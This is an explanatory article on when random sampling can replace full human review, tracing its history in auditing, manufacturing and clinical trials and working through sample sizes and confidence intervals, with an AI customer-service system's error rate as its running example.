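# Statistical sampling as a replacement for full human review

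## How checking a sample came to replace checking everything

Statistical sampling means checking a randomly chosen part of a large collection and drawing a conclusion about the whole. Factories and accountants use it to judge shipments and ledgers. The alternative is full review, in which a person checks every item before or after anyone uses it. Organisations mostly give up full review when they produce more than their reviewers can check.

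Suppose a firm's AI system writes 10,000 replies to customers every day, and 2% of them contain errors, such as the wrong refund amount or a delivery date nobody agreed to. The firm does not know this error rate. At three minutes per reply, reviewing them all would take 500 hours a day, the work of more than sixty people. The firm instead has its reviewers check a sample of 200 replies, which takes ten hours.

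Reviewers who check every reply can correct each wrong one, apart from any they misjudge. A random sample of 200 will contain about four wrong replies on an average day. The reviewers can correct those four, and the firm can estimate that roughly 2% of the day's replies were wrong, but the other 196 wrong replies remain uncorrected in customers' inboxes. The estimate may serve a firm well if it wants to know whether its system is good enough, but it is little help if a single wrong reply can do serious harm.

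### Terms

The population is all the items someone wants to draw a conclusion about, here one day's 10,000 replies. Reviewers draw their sample from a list, called the sampling frame, which may omit part of the population. Suppose the list is the firm's log, which records replies sent by e-mail but misses those sent through its phone app. A sample from that log, however large, gives no information about the replies sent through the app.

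In a random sample, items are picked by chance alone, each with a known probability. When software draws 200 of the 10,000 logged replies by random number, every reply has a one in fifty chance of being picked. The sample size is the number of items checked (200), and the sampling rate is the share of the population checked (2%). The error rate is the share of items that are wrong by a stated definition. It is also 2% here, but the two rates are unrelated, since checking more replies would raise the sampling rate without changing how many mistakes the system makes. The definition matters because two reviewers who disagree about whether a rude but accurate reply counts as wrong will report different error rates from the same 200 replies.

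Sampling risk is the chance that a sample leads to a different conclusion than full review would. Suppose the firm switches the system off if more than 3% of a day's replies are wrong. The true rate is 2%, so full review would leave the system running. But a random sample of 200 replies will contain seven or more wrong ones about one day in nine, by chance, and on those days the firm will switch off a system that meets its standard. The sample can also understate the errors. On nearly two days in a hundred it will contain none, although 200 wrong replies went out that day.

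Non-sampling risk is the chance that a reviewer misjudges a sampled item, as when a tired reviewer passes a reply that cites last year's returns policy. Unlike sampling risk, it does not shrink as the sample grows or disappear under full review. Sixty reviewers reading all day will probably make more of these mistakes in total than two will.

### Auditing

In the earliest well-documented audits in Britain, auditors reviewed everything and made corrections as they went. Maltby and Chandler describe in *Auditing* how the auditors of medieval manors questioned the local official aloud about his corn, livestock and rents. They struck out expenses they would not allow and charged him in cash for whatever was missing.

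By the late nineteenth century, as limited companies multiplied, accountants no longer agreed on how much checking they owed their clients. A court declared in 1885 that an auditor had to verify every item before he passed it. Dicksee's 1892 textbook, quoted by Maltby and Chandler, records that some auditors thought it enough to compare the balance sheet with the books while others wanted to trace every transaction back to its source, with "every shade of opinion" in between. In practice, the approach depended on the size of the client. According to *Introduction*, the opening chapter of a history of the British audit, auditors of large companies had to test selectively from the start. Elsewhere the older style of audit, in which staff checked vouchers and re-added columns, lasted much longer. Matthews (2006), drawing on oral history and postal questionnaires, found that it was typical in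 Britain until the 1960s. He attributes the later move to sampling to clients becoming bigger and more professional.

American auditors gave similar reasons and also cited cost. Carter's master's thesis in accounting, *An Investigation of the Applications of Statistical Method* (1951), summarized the profession's view that big business had made it necessary to test selected transactions, and that examining all of them would cost more than any benefit could justify. Auditors used their judgement to decide how much to test, based on the client's internal controls, the safeguards a company builds into its own bookkeeping, such as having one employee approve a payment and another record it. Hatherly's Glasgow thesis, *Auditing*, explains that an auditor can reduce detailed testing if an examination of the controls turns out well. If that examination would cost more than it saves, the auditor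 keeps testing at its old level and does not rely on the controls. If the accounts contain only a few items, the auditor may check them all.

These test checks were samples, but not random ones. An auditor would commonly pick two months of the year, go through their entries and, finding few errors, trust the other ten months. Carter objected that nobody could attach a degree of confidence to the result, and cited a calculation Robert Prytherch published in 1942. An auditor who examines two months has a 77% chance of finding at least one error if the year's errors are spread over six months, but only about a 17% chance if they are all in one month. The firm with the 10,000 replies would make the same mistake if its reviewers read the first 200 replies each morning and the system only went wrong after a price change at noon.

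Lewis Carman applied probability theory to auditing in a December 1933 article, which Carter names as the first in print on statistical auditing. Carman calculated how large a random sample must be to be likely to include at least one false entry. If 20 entries are false, a 15% sample will include at least one of them about 19 times in 20. Because an auditor does not know how many entries are false, Prytherch proposed assuming a number. In his example, the auditor had to check 60 entries in a ledger of 400 purchases, of which 20 might be false. With either method, an auditor who finds one false entry should look further, but the finding does not give him an error rate. Carter noted that ordinary practice had not changed by the time he wrote.

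Auditors were testing selectively long before they had a theory for it. Michael Power argued in a 1992 article, summarised by Maltby and Chandler, that the practice began about thirty years before the textbooks discussed it. He also argued that the talk of scientific sampling in the 1930s served to justify habits that had already proved cheap, and to make accountants look like members of a scientific profession. An earlier historian, Brown, had given a simpler account in 1962, in which techniques advanced as clients' controls improved. Carter's thesis gives Power some support. The leading American textbook, by Montgomery, based test checking on a mathematical assumption, and Carter remarked that Montgomery never specified the mathematics. But this evidence does not establish a motive, because the number of entries would have forced auditors of large companies to test selectively whatever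 they wrote about it afterwards.

The American accounting profession took up statistical sampling in earnest in the 1950s. *Statistical sampling and auditing* (1956) is an address from that year's annual meeting of the American Institute of Accountants, which later became the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA). Tucker and Lordi (1997), in *Early efforts of the U.S. public accounting profession*, trace the interest to dissatisfaction with the old test checks and to the example of large corporations, which were already using statistical samples in their own accounts. Some accountants also doubted that a traditional sample would hold up in court if a statistician attacked it, and the legal opinions that the institute obtained did a lot to win acceptance for the new methods. In 1962 the accounting firm Haskins & Sells adopted a sampling plan by its researcher Kenneth Stringer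 (Tucker, 1994). In Britain, audit samples probably did not become more sophisticated until the 1970s, when computers made the calculations practical. The AICPA's auditing standard on sampling, SAS 39, dates from 1981, according to the National Academies' *Bibliography of Statistical Practice in Auditing*, and the AICPA's guide, *Audit sampling*, dates from 1983.

### Manufacturing

In industry, the change began with telephone manufacturing. Juran's *A History of Managing for Quality in the United States* (1995) describes the inspection departments that American factories set up after separating planning from production. Inspectors commonly sampled raw materials but usually checked every finished item, which took many people. In about 1928, the Hawthorne Works of Western Electric, which made the Bell System's telephone equipment, had more than 40,000 employees, 5,200 of them in the quality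 department.

Hawthorne did use sampling, but by rule of thumb. The theory came from engineers at the Bell System's laboratories. According to NIST, the US standards institute, Walter Shewhart issued a memorandum on 16 May 1924 with a sketch of the first control chart, a graph for telling ordinary variation in a process from a real change. Hunter's *The First Control Chart* reproduces the memorandum, which was a reply to someone who wanted a better form of inspection report. Two years later a Bell team proposed that Hawthorne adopt the chart and base its sampling on probability.

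Harold Dodge studied how many items an inspector had to check to judge a whole batch, a group of items that the buyer accepts or rejects together (called a lot in the industrial literature). With Harry Romig, he worked out tables that gave the answer. Dodge and Romig (1929), in *A Method of Sampling Inspection*, described a way of keeping defective batches from the consumer at the least inspection expense. Sources differ on when the tables were ready. *Harold F. Dodge*, a biographical page from the American Society for Quality (ASQ), dates them to the early 1930s, while the textbook chapter *Introduction Historical Background* has a set complete by 1927. The 1929 paper makes the earlier date plausible. The tables were not generally published until January 1941, in Dodge and Romig (1941), *Single Sampling and Double Sampling Inspection Tables*.

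Some of these tables used the sample to decide which batches got full review. If a sample contained too many defective items, inspectors went through the entire batch and removed the bad ones, a procedure known as rectification. The customer-service firm could do the same only if it held back each day's replies until its reviewers had finished. Once the replies have gone out, the firm can do little about a bad sample except apologize. NIST's *What is Acceptance Sampling?* stresses that the purpose of such a sample is to decide whether a batch is likely to be acceptable, not to estimate its quality.

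Few American factories outside the Bell System took notice of statistical quality control at first, and by 1937 perhaps a dozen mass-production industries had put it into normal operation. The Second World War made sampling more necessary. Testing a bullet means firing it, so the army could not test every one, but if it tested none it might not discover the duds until battle. Rising output also made full inspection harder, as American production of military aircraft went from 6,000 in 1940 to 85,000 in 1943. At first the armed forces kept to their peacetime practice, which often meant inspecting every unit on delivery, and Juran records the massive problems of recruitment, training and staff turnover that followed. They then replaced their own improvised sampling with methods adapted from Bell's. The Army's ordnance tables came out in 1942.

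The wartime sampling scheme already had rules for switching to stricter inspection when a supplier's quality slipped. It grew into the military sampling standard MIL-STD-105, whose versions A to E appeared between 1950 and 1989 (Vandenbemden, 2024, *Brief History of ANSI/ASQ Z1.4*). The standard spread well beyond military purchasing. The Department of Defense cancelled it in 1995, but civilian versions continue it (ANSI/ASQ Z1.4 in the United States and ISO 2859-1 internationally).

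Dodge recalled "great pressures to save money" on the early work and an equal demand for simplicity. He and his colleagues raised the standard shop-floor sample from four items to five, partly because dividing by five is easier. During the war, government contracts covered all their costs, so companies had no reason to ask whether their statistical programmes were worth the money. When the contracts ended they did ask, and by Juran's account most of the programmes failed and companies cut them back.

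### AI outputs

An AI system that writes text brings back the inspectors' old problem and makes it worse, because its output can grow with more computing and no new staff. If the customer-service firm doubles its traffic to 20,000 replies a day, it needs twice as many reviewers to check the same share of them. If it keeps the reviewers it has, the sample size stays at 200 and the sampling rate drops from 2% to 1%. The estimated error rate is still almost as precise, since its precision depends on how many replies people check and very little on how many the system writes. But if the error rate is still 2%, the number of wrong replies that nobody catches rises from 196 to 396 a day. A manager who looks only at the estimated error rate will not see this increase.

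Automated checks now let some auditors go back to testing whole populations. In Compliance Week's *The technology transforming your annual audit*, Rick Ueltschy, managing partner of the accounting firm Crowe Horwath, expected auditors to end up monitoring transactions as their clients' systems record them. Chazen wrote to the *Journal of Accountancy* to object to an article in favour of 100% testing by software, because it could raise expectations of an audit to a level he thought unacceptable. The customer-service firm could use a short program to look up every order number in all 10,000 replies and flag those that do not exist. Checking whether a reply answered the customer's question is harder to automate. For that the firm needs people, or a second AI model whose marking somebody then has to check.

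## Deciding whether a sample can stand in for full review

An organisation that replaces full review with a sample accepts that some errors will go out unseen. Whether that is reasonable depends on whether anyone can undo an error after release, how bad the worst single error could be, whether the process is stable, whether checkers can recognise an error when they see it, and whether anyone will act on the result. Drug regulators reason in a similar way. Under the International Council for Harmonisation's common guideline for running clinical trials, the company or institution responsible for a trial should weigh how likely a harm is, how easily someone would detect it, and how it would affect the participants and the results.

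### A customer reply and a drug dose

If one of the firm's 10,000 customer replies promises the wrong refund, the firm can write again and pay the difference, losing some money and goodwill. A large hospital pharmacy might dispense 10,000 doses of medicine in a day. A doctor may be able to treat the effects of a wrong dose, but nobody can take it back once the patient has swallowed it. Pharmacists therefore have to check doses before release, because checking a sample of yesterday's doses can only protect later patients.

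An average also hides the worst single error. Suppose one of the day's 10,000 doses is ten times too strong. A random sample of 200 will include it about one day in fifty. On the other days, the pharmacy will miss the error and a patient will be in danger. The same error rate, 0.01%, would be excellent for customer replies, though a few mistakes could still do serious harm, such as telling a customer that a recalled heater is safe to use. But the firm can have people read every reply about product safety before it goes out, and sample the rest.

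A sample reflects the period it came from, so Monday's 200 replies are a poor guide to Wednesday's if the AI supplier updates its model on Tuesday. Continuous sampling helps, but it takes time to find a new fault. If checkers pick one in fifty outgoing items at random, an average of 49 faulty ones will go out before they check one. A fault that affects only one item in ten takes longer to find, but about 49 faulty items still go out first. That many errors could kill someone if the items are doses, while a firm that sent 49 wrong replies would spend a day apologising.

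Neither a sample nor full review will catch errors that the checker doesn't have the information to detect. A reviewer who can see only the customer's order can tell that a refund amount is wrong, but he needs to see the warehouse stock to tell that a delivery date is impossible. Similarly, a pharmacist who compares a label with a prescription may not discover that the doctor wrote the prescription for the wrong patient.

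Someone also has to act on what the checkers find. Under full review this happens almost automatically, since a pharmacist who notices a wrong dose does not hand it over, but with a sample, most of the errors are in items nobody has read. The firm planned to switch its system off if more than 3% of a day's replies were wrong. If no manager has the authority to do that, the only result of ten hours of reviewing is about four corrected replies a day.

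On these grounds the firm can sample most of its replies, while the pharmacy should check every dose.

### What full review misses

The case for checking every dose assumes that the checkers will catch the wrong ones. *The Role of Visual Inspection in the 21st Century*, by See, Drury and colleagues, reports that engineers often make this assumption when they write inspection procedures for their own products, and that it is false. On the simplest accept-or-reject tasks, inspectors get about one decision in a thousand wrong at best. Most inspection is more complex, and error rates of 20% to 30% are typical, though that figure dates from 1975. Inspectors miss defects much more often than they reject good items.

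Full human inspection misses some defects. *Visual Inspection Reliability for Precision Manufactured Parts* reports an experiment by Judi See of Sandia National Laboratories, in which 82 inspectors examined 140 parts for nuclear weapons, looking for eight defects. They correctly rejected 85% of the defective parts, so about one in seven got through. *100% Final Inspection is Not 100% Accurate*, a post on the manufacturing blog Lean Journey, gives a similar figure from Juran, about 87% effectiveness for full inspection, but this is second-hand. Rates also vary with the kind of inspection. For liquid penetrant testing, where a dye shows up cracks in a surface, See and colleagues cite detection rates of only about 50%. See's literature review, *Visual inspection* (2012), traced inspectors' errors to the task, the surroundings, the individual, the organisation and social pressure.

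Choosing better inspectors is hard. A Sandia team studied more than 1,000 American airport security officers and found that no test or group of tests explained more than 4% of the variation in how accurately they searched bags. Working conditions are easier to change. See and colleagues pass on a recommendation that nobody should inspect continuously for more than two hours. They warn that inspectors miss defects when rushed and raise false alarms when they have too much time. They also expect attention to slip further when a machine does the searching and a person only supervises it.

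People also miss more errors when errors are rare. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues first tested this in laboratory searches, in which people look for a target among other objects. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* summarises their result: searchers missed 7% of targets when half the displays contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect, where prevalence is the share of displays that contain a target. Miss rates can reach 40% when searchers are untrained and 10% of displays or fewer contain a target, according to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*.

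*Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* cites studies that found the effect even in trained radiologists and airport security officers, and others in which drivers overlooked road hazards more often when hazards were rare. Targets are often rare in real screening. In North America, only three or four of every 1,000 women screened for breast cancer have it, according to *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception*. Boredom may be one cause of the effect. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) had 60 people search for targets that appeared in either 10% or 50% of displays, and attributed most of the misses of rare targets to wandering attention.

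This tendency to miss rare targets is hard to correct. Wolfe's group tried seven remedies, including slowing people down and having two people search together, but only one improved detection of rare targets. The group mixed in short bursts of frequent targets and told people during those bursts whether they were right, which also led to more false alarms.

These experiments used pictures, and reading a customer reply is a different task, so the firm should not use their miss rates. But its reviewers face the same conditions. At three minutes per reply, a reviewer checks 160 replies in an eight-hour day, and about three of them are wrong.

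### Measuring quality and correcting errors

Sampling gives reviewers time to check each reply properly, though errors remain just as rare. Reviewers can work in short sessions and look up every refund amount instead of relying on noticing a wrong one. The firm can mix in replies it knows are wrong and tell reviewers afterwards which ones they missed. A colleague can recheck the few replies that reviewers reject, to remove false alarms.

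Suppose that 200 of 10,000 replies are wrong, and that tired reviewers reading every reply miss 30% of the errors, while careful reviewers of the sample miss 5%. The tired reviewers find 140 of the wrong replies and report an error rate of 1.4% instead of 2%. Their estimate will be about 0.6 percentage points too low every day, and hiring more people who work the same way will not help. If they also reject 1% of the good replies, they add 98 false alarms and report 2.4%, which is too high. The firm has no easy way to tell whether its estimate is too high or too low.

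The careful reviewers will report 1.9% on average, but a single day's sample of 200 is typically off by about one percentage point. On any one day, therefore, the tired full review that misses 30% of errors and raises no false alarms comes closer to the true rate. After five days and 1,000 replies, the careful reviewers' estimate is typically off by less than half a point if the error rate has held steady. After four weeks it is off by about a quarter of a point. By then the careful reviewers are more accurate than the tired ones, and even at six minutes a reply they work 100 hours a week, compared with 2,500 for full review.

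In that same week the tired reviewers correct 700 wrong replies and the careful ones correct 19. Because the pharmacy wants to stop wrong doses, a full review by tired reviewers that stops 70% of them is far better than a perfect check of 2% of replies.

Differences between reviewers also weaken both kinds of review. W. Edwards Deming, an American statistician, argued in *Some Theory on the Influence of the Inspector and Environmental Conditions* (1972) that the verdict on an item too often depends more on the inspection than on how well the factory made it. One inspector's verdicts resemble each other, so inspectors differ by more than chance would explain. Deming wanted managers to measure and reduce this influence. The firm could start by having its two reviewers mark the same 50 replies separately. Keeping sixty reviewers consistent would be much harder.

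### Evidence from clinical trials

The best direct comparisons of full and reduced checking come from clinical trials. Hospital staff copy details from patients' medical notes into the trial's records. Monitors from the sponsor, the organisation responsible for the trial, then compare those records with the original notes, a process called source data verification. Sponsors traditionally did this for most of the data, although regulators did not require it, and on-site monitoring of this kind can take up to a quarter of a trial's budget.

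*Evaluating Source Data Verification as a Quality Control Measure in Clinical Trials* (Sheetz, Wilson and colleagues, 2014) examined how much verification changed the data in 1,168 completed trials from 53 sponsors. The researchers counted a correction as a result of verification if site staff made it in response to a monitor's query or soon after a monitor's check. In the median trial, verification changed 1.1% of the data. All methods together, including automatic checks by the software, changed 3.7%. The researchers could not separate important data from trivial data, so the 1.1% does not show how many corrections mattered. All ten researchers worked for drug companies, which stood to save money from less verification, or for Medidata, the software company whose database they used.

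Verification may be more useful for finding what is missing. A monitor reading a patient's notes can spot, for example, a migraine that nobody entered in the trial's records. Sheetz and colleagues found that in the median trial, sites entered 7.5% of adverse events (medical problems that arise during a trial) within a day of a monitor's check, and 11.8% within a week. For serious adverse events, the figures were 1.7% and 3.6%. Some of these entries were probably just late, for instance because a laboratory result had only just arrived.

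Tudur Smith, Stocken and colleagues (2012), in *The Value of Source Data Verification in a Cancer Clinical Trial*, compared the results of one cancer trial with and without full verification. According to Sheetz and colleagues, most discrepancies were random copying errors that did not favour either treatment. Correcting them left the main conclusions unchanged but affected one secondary analysis. Full verification also missed four patients who should not have been in the trial.

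These studies looked back at trials that had already used heavy checking. *Risk-adapted monitoring is not inferior to extensive on-site monitoring* (Brosteanu, Schwarz and colleagues, 2017) reports ADAMON, a randomised comparison that assigned 213 sites in 11 academic trials to full or reduced monitoring. At the full-monitoring sites, monitors verified all the data for every patient. At the others, they checked key data for at least 20% of patients, or at least 50% if a site in an intermediate-risk trial had shown problems. They also confirmed that every patient existed and had given consent, so reduced monitoring was not a pure sample. Independent auditors who did not know which type of monitoring each site had received then looked for major violations that were still uncorrected.

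The full-monitoring sites received 2.1 times as many visits and took 2.7 times as much of the monitors' time. The auditors found no marked difference between the two groups in any of the 11 trials, and the researchers calculated that full monitoring could reduce the frequency of major findings by 8.2% at most. But the auditors found major problems in 996 (62%) of the 1,618 patient files they read, when the researchers had planned for 5% to 10%. The researchers suspect that complicated or badly justified trial rules caused many of the violations, and monitors cannot fix a trial's design by checking more of its records.

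ADAMON excluded high-risk trials, where the reduced scheme would have been almost as extensive as the full one. Its result therefore supports sampling only in low- or moderate-risk trials. In *Generating evidence on a risk-based monitoring approach in the academic setting*, a study of a Swiss hospital that used the ADAMON approach, three monitors said they saw its advantages but feared that with so few visits they would miss systematic errors.

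Sponsors can also send monitors to the sites that look most troubled. Stenning, Cragg and colleagues (2018), in *Triggered or routine site monitoring visits for randomised controlled trials*, tested this in three cancer trials. They matched 42 sites that had set off warning signs, such as late paperwork, with 42 similar sites that had set off fewer, but did not randomise them. Monitors found new major or critical problems at 88% of the flagged sites and 81% of the others, a difference that could be due to chance. When the researchers left out problems with renewing patients' consent, the gap widened to 86% against 60%. But a sponsor who visited only the flagged sites would still have missed serious problems at more than half of the others.

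Klatte, Pauli-Magnus and colleagues (2021), in *Monitoring strategies for clinical intervention studies*, reviewed the wider evidence on monitoring for Cochrane, an organisation that compiles medical evidence, and judged it limited in both quantity and quality. Hamidi, Eisenstein and colleagues (2024), in *Source Data Verification (SDV) quality in clinical research*, found no absolute measure of how accurate verification is. They object to cutting it back before anyone knows how many critical errors the remaining checks would miss. That is a fair objection to the 1.1% figure, which counts the errors that monitors corrected but leaves out those they overlooked. It is a weaker objection to ADAMON, where separate auditors examined both groups.

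Regulators have accepted sampling in clinical trials. The US Food and Drug Administration released its final version of the new ICH guideline in September 2025, according to *ICH E6(R3) Unpacked* (Galio, 2026). Under the guideline, monitors may check a sample of trial data against the original records, and should adjust the sample size if earlier results or other signs point to poor data. The most important data should still match the original records. Monitors should also confirm that participants gave consent and received the right drug at the right dose. The guideline mentions sampling only for the data, but it doesn't require a check of every dose.

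The trials show that full checking can cost twice as much without leaving fewer serious problems behind, so nobody should assume that it is safer without measuring it. But this result may not fully carry over to other work. Trial monitors have the original notes to compare against, while the firm's reviewers often have to judge whether a reply is right. A trial also compares averages, in which random copying errors largely cancel out, but that doesn't help a customer who gets the wrong refund or a patient who gets the wrong dose. Monitors are also only one safeguard in a trial, since software and data managers catch many errors too. An organisation with no other safeguard would be taking a bigger risk by cutting its checks.

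### Deming's all-or-none rule

If the error rate is known and stable, Deming advised checking everything or nothing. Checking an item costs a fixed amount and on average saves the error rate times the cost of a released error. The calculation is the same for every item, so if one is worth checking, they all are. The break-even error rate is the cost of a check divided by the cost of a released error. Suppose the error rate is 2% and a three-minute check costs the firm $1.50. If a wrong reply costs $50, the break-even rate is 3% and the firm should check nothing. If a wrong reply costs $150, the break-even rate is 1% and the firm should check everything. The decision changes when a wrong reply costs $75, or about $107 if reviewers miss 30% of the errors. Because the rule uses average costs, it suits errors about refunds better than errors that could lead to an overdose. It also leaves no role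 for a sample, because it assumes the error rate is known. In practice the firm doesn't know its error rate, which may change whenever its supplier updates the model. It needs a sample to find out whether the rate is above or below break-even, and further samples to notice if that changes.

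## Drawing the sample and choosing its size

To estimate its error rate, the firm first writes down what counts as an error, then lists the day's replies, draws some at random and has people check them. It reports how many were wrong, with an interval that shows how far the estimate could be from the truth.

### The procedure

A definition of an error should be specific enough that two reviewers would reach the same verdict on the same reply. "Unhelpful" is too vague, while "gives an amount, date or rule that the firm's records contradict" leaves less room for argument. The firm can count rude replies separately. Even simple definitions leave borderline cases. After the November 2026 election, Wyoming's counties hand-counted 5% of the ballots in certain races and compared the results with the machines' count. According to Wyoming Public Radio's *23 counties confirm machine tabulator accuracy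 after hand count audit* (2026), the discrepancies tended to come from counters who misread ballots with too many votes or none. In Campbell County, all ten discrepancies were mistakes by the people counting. Lindeman and Stark (2012), in *A Gentle Introduction to Risk-Limiting Audits*, advise officials to fix the rules for reading a ballot before an audit starts. The firm should likewise fix its definition before the review, because a reviewer who has already seen the results may be tempted to choose a convenient one.

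Next the firm needs a complete list of replies. Election auditors use a ballot manifest, which records how many ballots each box or bundle holds, and Lindeman and Stark tell them to check its total against the election results. The firm can compare the number of replies in its log with the number its systems sent, which would reveal the missing phone-app replies. An incomplete list misled the *Literary Digest*, an American magazine, in 1936. It collected more than two million responses to a presidential election poll but wrongly predicted a Republican win, because it had found people through magazine subscriptions and telephone directories, and those people leaned heavily Republican.

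The firm numbers the replies from 1 to 10,000 and has software pick 200 numbers at random. If a person picks "a few from here and there", as auditors sometimes do, nobody knows what chance each reply had of being picked. Election officials must also convince suspicious observers that the draw was fair. In Pennsylvania, ten employees rolled ten-sided dice to produce a 20-digit number, according to the Department of State's *Department of State Begins Risk-Limiting Audit of 2026 General Election* (2026). Auditors enter such a number, called a seed, into a random number generator. Anyone who enters the same seed into the same generator gets the same list of ballots, but nobody can predict the list before the dice are rolled. The firm probably doesn't need dice, but if it keeps its seed, an outsider can repeat the draw.

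The firm should also draw individual replies rather than whole hours of replies, since replies from the same hour may share a fault. Lindeman and Stark note that 100 ballots drawn individually can be almost as informative as 100 entire precincts. Georgia's 2022 audit counted more than 231,000 ballot cards because it sampled whole batches. Stark (2023) calculated that his method, which compares individual cards, would have needed about 1,300.

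Reviewers then have to check every reply in the sample. If they skip replies whose order records won't load, the hardest cases drop out and the error rate looks lower than it is. The firm can count such replies as wrong, or report how many it could not settle. Its report might read: "Four wrong out of 200, drawn at random from the 10,000 replies sent on 5 October, 95% interval 0.5% to 5%."

### When a sample contains no errors

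Suppose reviewers find nothing wrong in 200 replies. The true error rate could still be above zero, because a small sample can easily miss rare errors. If a share p of all replies is wrong, each reply drawn has a chance of 1 − p of being right. The chance that n replies are all right is therefore

(1 − p)^n

If 1% of replies are wrong, a sample of 200 will be clean about 13% of the time, so a clean sample does not rule out 1%. If 3% are wrong, it will be clean about once in 440 samples, so 3% is hard to believe. By convention, statisticians draw the line where a clean sample would have a 5% chance. Setting (1 − p)^n equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives

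p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

With n = 200, p is about 1.5%. This is the upper bound, at 95% confidence. The firm can turn the formula round to find how many clean replies it needs to rule out a given error rate:

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

Since ln(0.05) is almost exactly −3, and ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small, n is roughly 3/p.

| Error rate to rule out | Clean items needed | Quick estimate (3/p) |
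|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 60 |
| 1% | 299 | 300 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 3,000 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 30,000 |

Prytherch's 1942 auditor worked to nearly the same figure and had to check 60 entries if 20 in 400 might be false. Ruling out rare errors takes a lot of work. At three minutes a reply, checking the sample in the last row of the table would take one reviewer about nine months.

In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch and colleagues (1995) applied the 3/n rule, taken from the statistician Hanley, to published series of keyhole operations on the appendix and gallbladder. No series included an injury to a major blood vessel that led to death or the loss of a limb, but the upper bound on the risk ranged across the series from 4 in 1,000 operations to 12 in 100. They concluded that claims about safety based on one small series were premature or even irresponsible.

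The upper bound is a worst case, and a firm that uses it as an estimate will make mistakes. Suppose a wrong reply costs $150 and the break-even error rate is 1%. After one clean sample, a cautious manager might use 1.5% in the calculation and order full review, even though the true rate could be 0.2%. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that such caution can backfire in later decisions, and says it is "better to be candid than conservative". Its Bayesian alternative starts from what people already know and updates that with the sample. If the firm's samples have suggested 2% for months, one clean day was probably luck. The result depends on the starting information, though, and a supplier who wants to sell the system may start from an optimistic figure. The upper bound needs no such figure, so it is easier to agree on when the two sides don't trust each other.

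The table also gives only minimum sample sizes, because it assumes that the sample contains no errors. *Real world safety of methoxyflurane analgesia in the emergency setting* describes the planning of a safety study of the painkiller methoxyflurane. The researchers calculated that 1,250 patients without a liver problem would put the rate below 2.4 per 1,000, but they expected about 16 liver problems, so they added comparison groups. The firm would probably find errors too. It needs a sample of 99 replies with no errors to rule out an error rate of 3%, but at its true rate of 2% it will get one only about one time in seven.

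### When a sample contains errors

On a typical day, reviewers find four wrong replies in a sample of 200, so the estimated error rate is 2%, with a 95% interval from about 0.5% to 5%. The lower end is the error rate at which a sample would contain four or more errors only 2.5% of the time, and the upper end is the rate at which it would contain four or fewer only 2.5% of the time. A firm that cares only about the worst case can use a one-sided 95% bound, which puts the whole 5% probability at the upper end instead of splitting it between the two ends. This gives an upper bound of about 4.5%.

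The interval is wide because the sample contains so few errors. If the true rate were 1%, the firm would still find four or more errors about one day in seven, and if it were 4%, it would find four or fewer about one day in ten. A count of rare errors typically varies by about its square root, so a count of four varies by about two, or half, and a count of 16 varies by about four, or a quarter. To halve the width of the interval, the firm has to check about four times as many replies. If it finds 16 errors in 800, the interval runs from 1.1% to 3.2%.

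The interval also depends on the formula. The common textbook method, the Wald interval, adds and subtracts 1.96 standard errors, where the standard error is the typical distance between an estimate and the truth. For four errors in 200 it gives 0.1% to 3.9%, and for a sample with no errors it gives zero to zero, wrongly implying that the system never makes mistakes. *Approximate Recall Confidence Intervals* (2012) tested the method on samples of 20 and found that its nominal 95% intervals contained the true value only 85% of the time on average, compared with 95% for an alternative, the Wilson interval. The interval of 0.5% to 5% comes from a third method, Clopper–Pearson, which is guaranteed to contain the true rate at least 95% of the time. *Coverage-adjusted confidence intervals for a binomial proportion* (2012) criticises it as needlessly cautious, but the difference hardly matters for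 the firm, since Wilson gives 0.8% to 5.0%. Either is safer than Wald, which *The cost of using exact confidence intervals for a binomial proportion* (2013) advises against for general use.

The firm can choose a sample size by deciding which error rate it wants to rule out, and it needs a much larger sample if that rate is close to the true one. If the true rate is 5%, an inspector has to check 312 animals to get an average upper bound of 7.5%, and 1,564 to get one of 6%, according to *How many to sample?*, a guide to monitoring animal welfare. By the same method, the firm would have to check about 800 replies, or four days' samples, to show that its true rate of 2% is below 3%. *Binomial confidence intervals for rare events* (2021) recommends setting the margin of error relative to the size of the rate, because a margin of one percentage point is precise if 20% of replies are wrong but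 too wide to be useful if 0.5% are.

### Sample size and sampling rate

The standard error of an estimated error rate is

√(p(1 − p)/n)

For an error rate of 2% and a sample of 200, the standard error is 0.99 percentage points. The formula does not include the population size. The Macmillan textbook page *Sampling from large populations* compares sampling to tasting soup. If the pot is well stirred, the taste depends on the size of the spoon, however big the pot is. Smith (2004), in *A Sample/Population Size Activity*, notes that students find this very counterintuitive.

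The formula assumes that reviewers could draw the same reply twice. In practice they don't, so each reply they check leaves fewer unknown ones, and the estimate is slightly more precise than the formula gives. The finite population correction adjusts for this by multiplying the standard error by √(1 − n/N), where N is the population and n/N is the sampling rate. For a sample of 200, the standard error falls from 0.99 to 0.98 points when the population is 10,000 and stays at 0.99 when it is 1,000,000, so a population a hundred times larger adds only about 0.01 points. The correction matters only when reviewers check a large share of the population. If the firm sent only 400 replies a day and checked 200, the standard error would fall to 0.70 points.

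This is why "we check 2%" tells a reader little. Suppose three firms each check 2% of their replies and find nothing wrong.

| Replies sent | Replies checked (2%) | Upper bound on the error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 10 | 26% |
| 10,000 | 200 | 1.5% |
| 1,000,000 | 20,000 | 0.015% |

The smallest firm learns very little from its sample, because a quarter of its replies could still be wrong. Some election laws also set the sample size as a percentage of the ballots. Besides the audit that uses dice, Pennsylvania requires every county to recount a random 2% of its ballots or 2,000 ballots, whichever is fewer. A county with 10,000 ballots must recount 200. A county with a million must recount 2,000, or 0.2%, but its estimate will be about three times as precise as the smaller county's.

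The sampling rate does show roughly what share of the errors reviewers can correct.

### Stratified and targeted samples

A plain random sample can miss most of what happens in a small group. Georgia audited images of all 1,111,856 ballots cast in its June 2026 runoff and found 23 discrepancies, according to CBS News' *Georgia ballot audit finds 23 discrepancies out of more than 1.1 million*. All 23 were on hand-marked ballots, which made up about 3% of the total. A random sample of 200 ballots would have included about six hand-marked ones.

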